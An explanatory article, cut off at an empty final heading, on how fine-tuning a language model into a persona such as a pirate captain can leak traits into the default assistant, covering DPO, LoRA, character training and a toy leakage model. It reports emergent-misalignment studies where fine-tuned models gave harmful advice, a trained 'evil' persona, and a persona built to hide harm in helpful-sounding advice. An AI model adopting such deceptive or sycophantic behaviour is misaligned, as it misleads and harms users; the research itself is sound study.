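# Training language models to adopt a persona, and whether distinctive language keeps the persona separate

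## What it means to train a persona into a model

In work on language models, a persona is the character a model speaks as, including its manner, values and habits. Examples include the helpful assistant of a commercial chatbot, a pirate captain and a tax adviser. Developers can give a model a persona by asking for it in the prompt or by training the model further on text in that character's voice. Unlike prompting, training changes the model's weights, the stored numbers it uses in every conversation, so a habit learned from the pirate's replies may appear when nobody has asked for a pirate.

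One claim is that this side effect is smaller when the persona's language is more distinctive. A trait trained into a pirate persona would stay with that persona, while one trained into an ordinary-sounding professional would spread to the model's usual assistant.

### From next-token prediction to a default assistant

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which is first split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts the next token from the ones before it and writes a whole reply by repeating that step, as Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of his course on training chat models. A model that has only been trained to do this on a large body of text is called a base model, and it continues text without necessarily answering questions. In an example from *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook RLHF Book, a base model given a question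 about the capital of France might continue with one about the capital of Germany, while a model trained to follow instructions replies that the capital of France is Paris.

Personas arise because predicting human text well means predicting what many different people would say. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason base models can play different characters. Further training, called post-training, then teaches the model to play one particular character, a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

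This character reaches the model through a chat format. Software wraps each message in special markers that give its role (system, user or assistant) and joins the messages into one sequence. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. The system message, or system prompt, comes first and holds instructions that the user normally does not see. RLHF Book gives the example of a system prompt that asks for a friendly chatbot who always answers like a pirate. This kind of instruction is called a role prompt, and the model processes it as a few more tokens near the start of the text.

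The default assistant is the persona a chat model shows when no prompt asks for another. Some personas resemble it much more than others. Lu and colleagues prompted three open models to play 275 roles and compared each model's internal activity in those roles with its activity as the default assistant. In one of the models, Qwen 3 32B, the pirate was among the roles least similar to the assistant, while consultants, reviewers and analysts were near the assistant's end of the main dimension along which roles differed. This gives some basis for contrasting a distinctive persona with a professional one, but a pirate differs from a consultant in much more than vocabulary, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of wording.

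### How further training changes the model

The simplest way to change a model's behaviour by training is supervised fine-tuning. Each training example pairs a prompt with a reply worth imitating. The training procedure adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which for one example is

loss = − Σ log p(reply token | prompt, earlier reply tokens).

The training loss usually includes only the tokens of the reply. The model still conditions on the prompt when predicting those tokens, but training does not teach it to write the prompt. Persona fine-tuning applies this procedure, or another training method, to replies in a persona's voice.

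Suppose the system prompt describes a pirate captain. Each update makes the captain's reply more probable after that prompt, and the loss contains no term for any other prompt. The model's behavior with an empty system prompt then depends on how the change in its weights generalizes. The training data don't constrain that behavior unless they also include examples with other prompts.

Preference training adds a reply to avoid. The common method is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each example has a prompt *x*, a chosen reply *c* and a rejected reply *r*. With π for the model in training and π₀ for a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it stood at the start, the method computes a margin and a loss:

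m = β · [ log( π(c|x) / π₀(c|x) ) − log( π(r|x) / π₀(r|x) ) ]

loss = − log σ(m)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the reference copy. An update pushes the chosen reply's probability up and the rejected reply's down, and it pushes hardest on pairs the model currently ranks the wrong way round. The loss depends only on the gap between the two replies. Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that both probabilities can fall in practice, provided the rejected reply's falls further, and that nobody is quite sure where the lost probability goes. In persona work the rejected reply is often the default assistant's answer, so DPO can train the model away from the old manner as well as towards the new one.

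Most of the smaller experiments do not update all the weights. They use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. The method freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A:

h = W₀x + BAx

A W₀ with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32 (the shared inner dimension of B and A), B and A together hold about 262,000. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. Hu and colleagues cut the file for one fine-tuned version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. An operator can swap such adapters in and out, or merge one permanently into the weights.

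LoRA can keep personas separate across deployments, because removing the adapter restores the original model unchanged. While the adapter is active, however, it adds the term BAx to the computation regardless of the prompt, so storing a persona in its own file does not by itself tie that persona to its own prompt.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) used a fairly typical set-up: rank-32 adapters, a loss on the assistant's tokens alone, and one pass over 5,400 examples. The paper studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated areas. For example, in OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), GPT-4o was trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice and then suggested ideas such as robbing a bank when asked for ways to make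 money quickly. Vetter and colleagues trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and the models gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% after training on sound advice in the same fields.

### With the role prompt, with training, or with both

Experiments on personas follow three designs, and applying results from one design to another requires justification. In the invented examples below, the trait (the behaviour whose learning an experimenter wants to measure) is flattery.

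| Design | System prompt | User's question | Reply | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompt, no training | "You are a pirate captain who praises every plan." | "Can I repaint my shed in an afternoon?" | "Arr, a glorious plan! One dry afternoon be plenty." (the model writes this itself) | None |
| Training with the role prompt kept | "You are a pirate captain." | The same | The same, supplied as training data | The reply becomes more probable after this role prompt |
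| Training with the role prompt removed | None | The same | The same, supplied as training data | The reply becomes more probable after the default prompt |

A role prompt without training relies on what the model can already do. In *Lecture 13*, Lambert ranks prompting as the lightest form of control over character, below direct manipulation of the model's internal activity and below training, and says it "gets shockingly far, but not stable". The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so a new conversation without it starts from the same default assistant as before.

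Fine-tuning changes what a model predicts about text in general, while a prompt gives it a context to continue. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a toy example. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the same list does not predict 64 at the start of a new text, although it quickly picks up the pattern once a count begins.

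When the role prompt stays in the training data, the training examples pair the pirate's replies with a description of the pirate. The developer hopes that the model learns to flatter only when it plays the pirate. Leakage is interesting to measure in this design because the default prompt never appeared next to the trait during training. The role prompt kept in training in the table describes a pirate but doesn't mention praise, so the model has to learn flattery from the replies. If the prompt asked for flattery outright, the exercise would become inoculation prompting, which requests an unwanted trait during training so that the model shows less of it later without the request.

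Removing the role prompt has the opposite aim: the persona should become the default. The idea goes back at least to Askell and colleagues, who had a prompt of fourteen model conversations, about 4,600 words long, that made a base model behave like a polite and accurate assistant. They wanted its effect without having to supply it each time. Their answer was context distillation, which trains the model without the prompt to match the probabilities that the original model gives with the prompt in place:

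loss = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X) )

C is the prompt, X is other text, p₀ is the original model, p is the model in training, and KL is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. On many of the evaluations, the distilled model did about as well as the prompted one. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) describes the two models as a teacher and a student, which start out identical and differ only in their inputs. According to *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024), Choi and colleagues applied this method in 2022 to short prompts, including some that define a persona.

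The present-day version is character training, which Lambert's *Crafting Model Character and Products* defines as changing the weights to give a model a stable base persona. Lambert describes it as largely unexplored in public research as of mid-2026. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) presents an open implementation, in which a teacher model receives a written description of the character and a student model learns to answer in that character without the description. If a model is trained this way to have a flattering character and then flatters users under the default prompt, the training has worked as designed, and it would be wrong to call the flattery leakage.

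### Where the unusual wording sits

"Distinctive language" can mean unusual words in the role prompt, in the style of the replies, or in the trait itself.

A training example might pair the role prompt "Ye be Cap'n Blacktooth, terror o' the seven seas" with replies in standard English that flatter the user. The odd wording is only in the input, so the model conditions on it while learning to flatter but never has to produce it. The default prompt used at test time has none of those words, so their presence or absence could signal whether to flatter.

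The distinctive language can instead be in the replies, with "arr" and "ye" throughout and a bland role prompt or none. These tokens count in the loss, so the model learns to write them. They can also influence the flattery, since each token of a reply depends on the tokens before it, but only once the reply has started in dialect. Whether it starts that way under the default prompt is itself a question about leakage. Maiya and colleagues' poetic assistant also has its unusual wording in the replies. When asked where to buy steroids, it declines with an image of rivers carving stone. It learned this style from examples whose prompts never told it to be a poet.

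In other experiments, the trait is itself a matter of wording, such as answering in French or mentioning bees. A simple program can count these traits, but they are poorly suited to testing the claim about pirates. If the trait is answering in French, the style and the trait are the same thing, so no measurement can show that the style confined the trait.

In a natural pirate dataset, the role prompt names a pirate, the replies are in dialect, and the flattery uses nautical phrases. A developer would welcome low leakage from such data but could not tell which of these features caused it. Comparing the data with a tax adviser's would not identify the cause either, because the two characters also differ in their values, their expertise and their similarity to the default assistant. A clean test of whether distinctive language keeps the persona separate would hold the character and the trait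 fixed and change the wording in one place at a time.

### Gain, leakage and specificity

To compare experiments, it helps to put the results on one scale. Let the gain G be the rise in the trait under the persona's prompt, from before training to after it. Let the leakage L be the rise in the same trait under the default prompt. Specificity is then

S = 1 − L/G

An S of 1 means that the default assistant did not change, and 0 means that it took up the trait as much as the persona did. The index is defined here for convenience and is not an established measure. It suits training that keeps the role prompt. If training removes the role prompt and the persona's prompt is the same as the default prompt, L equals G, so S is 0 by definition.

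Suppose training with a pirate persona raises the share of flattering replies from 5% to 85% under the pirate prompt, and from 2% to 18% under the default prompt. Then G is 80 percentage points, L is 16, and S is 0.8. If the same training with an adviser persona produces the same gain but raises flattery under the default prompt from 2% to 66%, L is 64 points and S is 0.2. These invented numbers illustrate what the claim about distinctive language predicts, but they are not evidence for it.

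The index is unstable when G is small. An error of two points in L shifts S by 0.025 if G is 80 points, but by 0.4 if G is 5. Errors of that size are common. Vetter and colleagues graded 240 replies per model, and if the true rate is 10%, the rate measured from 240 independent replies has a standard error of about two points. S can also fall below 0 if the default assistant gains more than the persona does, or rise above 1 if the trait becomes rarer under the default prompt. L needs to be reported alongside S because S doesn't show the absolute size of the leak, and a leak of 1 point out of 5 gives the same S as a leak of 16 out of 80.

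Both quantities depend on how the trait is graded. Vetter and colleagues had another language model score each answer from 0 to 100, and called an answer misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Wang and colleagues used a stricter grader. Raw rates from two such studies are not comparable. A ratio of two rises measured by the same grader is somewhat easier to compare across studies, but a strict threshold may still distort it by excluding mild cases under the default prompt while counting blatant ones under the persona's prompt.

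"The default prompt" can also mean several things. Lu and colleagues recorded default behaviour with four system prompts that told the model to respond normally, and also with no system prompt. An experiment that tests only one of these conditions could miss leakage under the others.

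## Theory: why distinctive language might make learning more specific

Training on a pirate's replies can change the default assistant because the same weights produce both characters. How much the default changes should depend on how similarly the network responds to the two characters' prompts, and odd wording may make those responses less similar. A small mathematical model illustrates this argument with numbers that do not come from a real network. It also shows other ways a trait can stay confined to the pirate, some of which have little to do with vocabulary.

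### Distance between prompts

Let each prompt p be a vector x_p of length 1, and let the model's readiness to flatter after that prompt be

z(p) = −4 + w · x_p

The quantity z is a logit, the logarithm of the odds. A logit of −4 means a probability of 1.8%, 0 means 50% and +2 means 88%. The trainable weights w start at zero, so flattery starts out equally rare under every prompt. Training on flattering replies under the pirate prompt lowers the loss −log σ(z), and each step moves the weights along the pirate's own vector:

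Δw = η · (1 − σ(z(pirate))) · x_pirate

Here η is the learning rate, and the term in brackets is the remaining error, which shrinks as flattery becomes more probable. If the steps add up to a · x_pirate, the logit for flattery rises by a under the pirate prompt and by a · c under the default prompt, where c is the cosine of the angle between the two prompt vectors.

Suppose training takes the pirate from −4 to +2, so that a = 6. With c = 0.9, the default rises by 5.4 to 1.4, a probability of 80%. With c = 0.3, it rises by 1.8 to −2.2, a probability of 10%. The specificity index S is about 0.09 in the first case and 0.91 in the second. In this model, the claim about distinctive language is that c is smaller for a pirate than for a tax adviser.

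The amount of training also matters. If training continues until the pirate reaches +4, the pirate's flattery rises only from 88% to 98%, but with c = 0.3 the default's rises from 10% to 17%. A comparison of two personas is therefore fair only if their gains are roughly equal.

Real networks have a counterpart to this cosine. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a formula from Ren and Sutherland for the effect of one small training step at prompt x on the prediction at another prompt x′:

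Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

G is the error at the trained prompt, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes as the source of the update's "energy and direction". K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, compares how the outputs at the two prompts respond to small changes in the weights. A converts the result into log-probabilities. In the small model, K is c.

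K measures similarity between gradients, while Lu and colleagues' distances between personas compare internal activity, so those distances are only indirect evidence about c. It is also unclear how much a few odd words can lower c, because the two prompts share the chat markers and often the same kind of question, and a role prompt may be one line in a context of several hundred tokens.

### What the role prompt already elicits

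Now suppose the role prompt raises flattery to a logit of 0 before any training. Training has to add only 2 to reach the same +2. Even at c = 0.9, the default then rises by 1.8 and ends at −2.2, exactly where it ended with the distant prompt. In general,

default after training = −4 + c · (target − persona's logit before training)

| Role prompt | c | Persona's logit before training | Rise needed to reach +2 | Default's logit after training | Default's rate of flattery |
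|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the default | 0.9 | −4 | 6 | 1.4 | 80% |
| Distant | 0.3 | −4 | 6 | −2.2 | 10% |
| Close, already elicits flattery | 0.9 | 0 | 2 | −2.2 | 10% |
| Distant, already elicits flattery | 0.3 | 0 | 2 | −3.4 | 3% |
| Distant, discourages flattery | 0.3 | −6 | 8 | −1.6 | 17% |

A pirate may differ from an adviser in both columns, so low leakage from pirate data does not show which difference was responsible. The two differences can also have opposite effects. "Terror o' the seven seas" is distinctive wording, but it hardly suggests someone who compliments people. An experimenter can easily check this by measuring the trait under each role prompt before training.

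When the prompt already elicits flattery half the time, training adds only 38 percentage points, so the same 8-point leak gives an index S of 0.79 instead of 0.91.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give a more formal version of the idea. For training that maximises a reward r while staying near a starting model π₀, the best possible model is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

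They split the reward into a sum of scores, one for each concept that the preferred replies express. If a prompt already makes replies with some concept more likely, π₀ accounts for that part of the reward, and the weights only have to learn the rest. The split assumes that the concepts are statistically independent, but dialect and manner are unlikely to be independent in text about pirates.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, measured this effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using training replies in an "evil" persona. Before training, the average loss on those replies was 3.70 per token. Adding prompts that elicit evil behaviour lowered it to 3.36, while neutral prompts raised it slightly, to 3.83. Only the eliciting prompts brought the training signal along the model's internal "evil" direction close to zero. When tested without the prompts after training, the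 model scored about 32 out of 100 for evil if it had trained with the eliciting prompts and 92 if it had trained without them.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) separate the effect of a prompt's wording from the effect of the trait it elicits. They first trained a model to answer in capitals when the system prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". In a second round of training, prompts that used such a learned association could keep the trait from generalising. The same prompts, which were not distinctively worded, did not work before the model had learned the association.

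In other cases the two are harder to separate. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that several of its prompts often failed to elicit bad behaviour, so it tested ten rephrasings and kept "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor". That prompt is more vivid than an ordinary assistant prompt, but it is also an instruction to play a villain.

### Contrast examples

So far, the training data have contained only the persona's prompt. Contrast examples add other prompts with replies that lack the trait, such as plain answers under the default prompt. In the vector model, the smallest weight change that raises the pirate by 6 and leaves the default where it was is

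Δw = 6 · (x_pirate − c · x_default) / (1 − c²)

Its length is 6 / √(1 − c²), which is 13.8 at c = 0.9 and 6.3 at c = 0.3. Full separation is possible in both cases, but the close pair needs a change more than twice as large. The close pair also separates seven times more slowly, because gradient descent with a squared-error loss learns the difference between the two prompts at a rate proportional to 1 − c.

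When the training data has no contrast examples, distinctive language limits how much a persona leaks. Adding contrast examples can make an adviser persona as specific as a pirate persona if training goes on long enough, though distinctive language still makes the separation easier to learn. If a study mixes ordinary assistant data into its pirate data, low leakage therefore can't be attributed to the dialect alone.

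Protecting the default prompt does not protect every other prompt. For example, suppose the adviser has c = 0.9 and a third prompt, perhaps for an accountant, has a cosine of 0.9 with the adviser and 0.8 with the default. Training on the adviser alone raises the accountant's logit by 5.4. Training on both the adviser and contrast examples for the default raises it by 5.7, because the weights now move in the direction that distinguishes the adviser from the default, and the accountant shares much of that difference.

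This is a reason to vary the contrast prompts. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) divides its clean examples among neutral prompts, unrelated statements and two kinds of prompt that negate the request for the unwanted trait. The neutral group includes the standard assistant prompt, an entry with no system message and 48 variants.

### The Persona Selection Model

The vector model reduces a persona to a point in space. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, treat training as evidence about a character. On their account, post-training refines the Assistant, one of the many characters a base model can play. Given an input x and a training reply y, they ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" Training on the pair should make the Assistant more like that character.

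The formal statement, which appears in the forum version of *the persona selection model*, has the shape of Bayes' rule. With h for a hypothesis about the Assistant,

P(h | x, y) ∝ P(h) · P(y | x, h)

Training on a reply shifts weight towards the hypotheses about the Assistant that predicted it. This leaves a range of possible Assistants, which the prompt narrows further at run time. Some of the evidence for this view comes from models' internal activity. After Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on bad car advice, it suggested robbing a bank. They found a "toxic persona" feature in the model's activity that most strongly controlled such behaviour. According to Marks and colleagues, the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

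Marks and colleagues write mainly about the default Assistant, so applying their model to a trained pirate captain persona takes an extra step. One hypothesis is that all the model's characters flatter, and another is that only the captain does. If the role prompt stays in the training data, both hypotheses predict flattering replies from the captain equally well, so even ten thousand such replies don't change the odds between them.

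The result then depends on the prior probability the model assigns to the captain having a trait the Assistant lacks. A pirate already differs from the Assistant in so many ways that one more difference is plausible, whereas a tax adviser who shares the Assistant's manner probably shares its habits too. This supports the prediction that learning is more specific with a pirate persona, but it attributes the effect to the character rather than the language, so learning should be about as specific with a pirate described in plain English.

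Contrast examples supply the missing evidence. Suppose a plain answer under the default prompt has a probability of 0.1 if everyone flatters and 0.98 if only the captain does. Three independent examples of this kind multiply the odds that only the captain flatters by more than 900.

Without the role prompt, the prediction reverses, and distinctive language should change the default Assistant more quickly. Every reply follows the default prompt, so every reply is evidence about the default Assistant. If an ordinary assistant would produce a given reply in dialect once in a million times, and an assistant that is really a pirate would produce it once in a hundred, one example multiplies the odds that the assistant is a pirate by 10,000. A flattering reply in an adviser's standard English might shift the odds by only a factor of 5. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why a model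 trained to use archaic bird names began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century.

A model can learn to associate a trait with a name without any unusual style. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of German replies.

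The value of these predictions is disputed. In the comments on *the persona selection model*, one reader objected that the authors could have explained the opposite result just as plausibly. The reader argued that most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers, so a model that stayed benign after training on such code would also have fitted the theory. One of the authors replied that the code in the original experiment looked egregious or malicious, and that a benign result could not reasonably have counted in the theory's favour.

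The objection is stronger for the pirate. The theory is consistent with low leakage, because the role explains the flattery, but also with high leakage, if the model represents the captain as the usual Assistant playing a part. A firm prediction would require estimating the prior odds before training. Another commenter's suggestion would be a start: describe characters by a "metric" (how close they are under gradient descent) and a "measure" (how simple or common they are).

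Marks and colleagues do not claim that training is literally Bayesian updating, and they consider the view that fine-tuning is just conditioning somewhat too strong for the evidence. In one of their tests, the model continued a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and a harmful one. It wrote the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across many variants of the test, the base model typically gave both outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected text written in the user's voice. One explanation the paper offers is "persona leakage", in which training the Assistant strengthens its traits in everything the model writes. If so, marking a change of speaker does not fully confine a trait to one speaker.

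*Story Imprinting* (2026) found that its Assistant picked up habits from human characters in stories, and says this may conflict with the Persona Selection Model. But the Assistant picked up more from characters who resembled it, as the distance argument would predict.

Marks and colleagues also describe persona swapping. A model trained to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics might learn to play a character who lies about them, or it might switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. Leakage from a pirate persona could likewise take two forms. If training strengthened flattery in general, the default assistant should flatter in standard English. If training made the model more likely to switch to the pirate, flattery and dialect should appear together. A grader would need to score dialect as well as flattery to distinguish the two.

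### Learning the style or the words instead of the character

Distinctive replies may teach mostly style. Suppose a pirate reply has ten dialect tokens, each with a probability of 0.01 before training, and four tokens that carry the flattery, each with a probability of 0.1. The dialect then accounts for about 46 nats of loss and the flattery for about 9, so early training will mainly reduce the loss on the dialect. If training stops there, the model talks like a pirate but hardly flatters anyone. Low leakage under the default prompt would then be weak evidence that distinctive language keeps the persona separate, because the model has learned little flattery that could leak.

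A role prompt that already elicits dialect would reduce this problem, because more of the loss would then come from the flattery. *Story Imprinting* makes a related point about surface habits. If every character in the training stories opens with "YEAH", a model can copy the rule without learning anything about the characters. The paper therefore looks for traits that a model has to infer from events.

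A model may also learn to associate a trait with a phrase in its prompts. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* calls a trait conditionalized to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, the trait is much stronger with that pattern than under a varied set of prompts without it. In the pure form of this effect, any fixed pattern can produce it. The paper reports training models with prompts unrelated to the traits, such as "You are Elizabeth, a perfume designer in New York." In some set-ups, these irrelevant prompts kept traits from appearing under other prompts. In one, where the model learned to answer in Spanish and in capitals, they made the traits spread more widely. Grant and colleagues found that arbitrary prompts gave little protection, leaving 95% to 97% of the evil behaviour in place, although some of the behaviour did depend on keeping the same system prompt at test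 time.

If repeating a bland sentence can be enough to make learning specific, a pirate's vocabulary is not necessary. A trait tied to the word "Blacktooth" rather than to the captain could also vanish when an operator rewords the role prompt, or appear when a user mentions a dog called Blacktooth. A test that compares only the original role prompt with the default prompt would show high specificity whether the trait was tied to the word or to the captain. Distinguishing the two would take one more prompt that describes the same captain in new words and another that uses the old words for something else.

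### Where the vector model breaks down

The vector model holds c fixed while the weights change, but in a real network, training can also change K. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested the fixed-kernel picture on 14 language tasks and found that it often held when a prompt recast the task as filling in a missing word. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) connects the fixed-kernel picture to fine-tuning that stays close to a linear approximation around the starting weights.

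The kernel changes during fine-tuning, but its overall pattern may change little. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports cosine similarities above 0.99 between the kernel at the start of training and later on. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites a similar finding by Ren and Sutherland that the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly stable.

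This makes a fixed c a reasonable first approximation, but the similarity between one particular pirate prompt and the default could still change. Two kernels with a cosine similarity of 0.99 can differ by a component about 14% as large as the whole, and that difference could be concentrated in a few pairs of prompts.

More direct evidence counts against describing a trait as a single number along one direction. When Grant and colleagues removed the part of the training signal that ran along the "evil" direction, the model learned to be evil almost as well as before, scoring 89.6 instead of 90.0. Removing it did not weaken the protection from eliciting prompts either, so those prompts protect through a mechanism that this direction doesn't capture.

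A single vector per prompt is also too simple to represent a whole reply. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies Ren and Sutherland's formula only to the first token, since each later token depends on the ones already written. If the default assistant opens with "Arr", its context now resembles the pirate training data, and flattery becomes more likely for the rest of the reply. The effective c can be low at the start of an answer and high a few words later, so leakage may appear as some replies written entirely in the pirate persona rather than as a slight rise in flattery across all replies.

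Finally, a real network can learn new internal features that distinguish two prompts, whereas the vector model fixes the difficulty of separating an adviser from the default at 13.8. Training on contrast examples could produce a feature that responds only to the adviser's prompt, which would lower c during training and make the rest of the separation easier. The vector model therefore probably overstates the adviser's disadvantage when the data includes contrast examples.

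## Role prompts compared with character training

A role prompt can't affect later conversations, but it can still change behavior it doesn't mention. A prompt that only tells a model to play a pirate may also make it more willing to take risks or worse at arithmetic. Character training uses no role prompt and tries to train the whole character into the model's weights.

### What a role prompt changes

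In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave 162 one-line personas to seven models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Each prompt began "You are a" and named an occupation, a religion, an ideology, a politician or some other kind of person. The models answered questions from five datasets. The experiment also used "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it to test how much wording alone mattered.

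The paraphrases mostly scored close to a model with no persona, while scores for the 162 personas varied more. GPT-3.5's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, differed by 38.56 percentage points between the best persona (an asexual person) and the worst (a person with a fascist ideology). GPT-4 had the smallest gap of the seven models, at 4.58 points averaged over the datasets. A range over 162 prompts tends to be wider than a range over 30 even if the personas have no effect, but that is unlikely to explain a gap as large as GPT-3.5's. The models are old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current ones.

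Professional personas had narrow benefits. Averaged over the models, "psychologist" ranked first on psychology questions, 20th on social science and 56th on all of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Using no persona ranked first on the full test. A persona can sound much like the default assistant and still perform differently.

The effect of a persona prompt also depends on the model and on the exact wording. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, and measured how much this shifted the log-odds of a forced choice. They tested 57 attributes in seven pairs of open models, each made up of a base model and the same model after further training. For each attribute they fitted a "gain", the factor by which the further training multiplied the attribute's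 effect.

Training changed the effects of different persona attributes by different amounts. In the OLMo-3 pair, it strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. Fitting a separate gain for each attribute, rather than one gain for all of them, cut the typical error on new questions from 1.054 to 1.010 in log-odds. This improvement was modest but held up under every check. Most of the uneven change came from supervised fine-tuning. The DPO step that followed it in three of the models came much closer to scaling all the effects equally.

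Gains taken from a different pair of models and rescaled by one factor predicted worse than a single shared gain in 40 of 42 transfers. Rewording the prompt also made predictions worse, and newly fitted gains beat the old ones in all six pairs tested. Changing only the examples in the prompt, or the country it mentioned, often did not make predictions worse.

A pirate experiment with one role prompt per character may therefore measure the quirks of particular prompts.

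### When a prompted trait affects other choices

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, found that changing a user's stated risk preference also shifted unrelated everyday choices in all 13 models they tested. For example, telling a model that a user likes financial risk could change whether it picks a vivid tangerine or a muted pewter phone case for them. This is defensible when the prompt says nothing about colour, since tastes in risk and colour may well go together in the model's training text. A harder test is whether the prompt can stop the risk preference from affecting the choice of colour.

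Ren and colleagues tested two kinds of prompt on five open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. One stated a definite preference on a matter unrelated to the main trait, such as muted finishes, and the other said the user had no preference on it. A scenario failed if changing the main trait moved the probability of the unrelated choice by more than 0.15. At most 3.6% of 477 scenarios failed when the prompt stated a definite preference, compared with 37.7% to 76.3%, depending on the model, when it said the user had none. Ren and colleagues call this difference the neutrality gap. A definite preference is easier to satisfy because the model only has to pick the named option.

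The size of the gap depends on the traits. On questions that paired risk with a choice between equally saturated red and blue, two of the five models almost never failed, while two others failed on more than 80% of them.

The models could usually repeat the statement they failed to act on. In a simulated investment task, the prompt said that the user had no colour preference and that the funds' brochure colours were random. A risk-loving persona was 95 percentage points more likely than a cautious one to choose the volatile fund when that fund had the vivid brochure. With the colours swapped, the difference was 69.5 points. Three of the five models showed large gaps of this kind, and two of them, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-2-27B, correctly reported that the user had no colour preference at least 97% of the time.

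Ren and colleagues found that stating the persona's scope helped little. They tried explicit limits on what the trait should affect, outright prohibitions and long backstories, but none consistently stopped the trait from spilling into other behavior. With backstories, 40.5% to 71.1% of scenarios still failed. A scope limit worked better when combined with an ordinary default for everything else, because the default specified which option to choose. Over ten-turn conversations, this combination reduced the spill on all eight models accessed through an API, but it kept the spill small at every turn without weakening the intended trait on only three of them.

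This spill occurs under the persona's own prompt, so it isn't leakage. But it means that a captain described only by his ship and his beard may be more inclined to flatter or gamble even before training, so training would have to change the weights less. The results also suggest that telling a model to confine the captain's habits to the captain would work less well than telling it how to behave when it isn't playing him. That is an extrapolation, because these experiments simulated ordinary users, not fictional characters.

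### How Open Character Training works

According to *Tracing the Persona Circuit*, models prompted to play a character often drift back to a generic assistant style in longer conversations, in many cases because the requested personality is present inside the model but too weak to overcome its default. Character training tries to change that default.

Maiya and colleagues trained 11 personas into each of three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Eight are mainly about manner: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The other three are more about values: a loving persona, a "flourishing" one that tells hard truths and puts humanity's good first, and a misaligned one that hides harm in helpful-sounding advice. The poetic persona, which uses metaphor and rhyme, is probably the closest to a pirate.

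Training begins with a constitution, a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous constitution includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, acts as the teacher. It receives the constitution in a system prompt, and its reasoning begins with prewritten text that commits it to the listed traits. It then answers general questions and questions written to bring out each statement. The student model answers the same questions with no instructions.

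For DPO, the teacher's reply is labeled as chosen and the student's as rejected. The training examples leave out the teacher's system prompt and reasoning. Because different models wrote the two replies, they differ in more than character, and the student may also pick up some of the teacher's general habits.

The next stage uses text that the student writes about itself. The student, now partly in character, answers ten reflective prompts a thousand times each, writing, for example, a letter to an old version of itself or an encyclopaedia-style biography. The nonchalant Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The student also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself, half unguided and half steered towards introspection.

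The student writes all 12,000 transcripts with the constitution present, but Maiya and colleagues remove it before training on them. The conversations keep a short system prompt that identifies the other speaker as a copy of the student but lists no traits. Supervised fine-tuning on the transcripts is the last step in training the persona.

This design can show how completely a persona replaces the default assistant, and whether the persona has become tied to some other feature of the training data. Because the role prompt is gone, it can't show whether a poet persona stays separate from the default.

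### Attempts to break character

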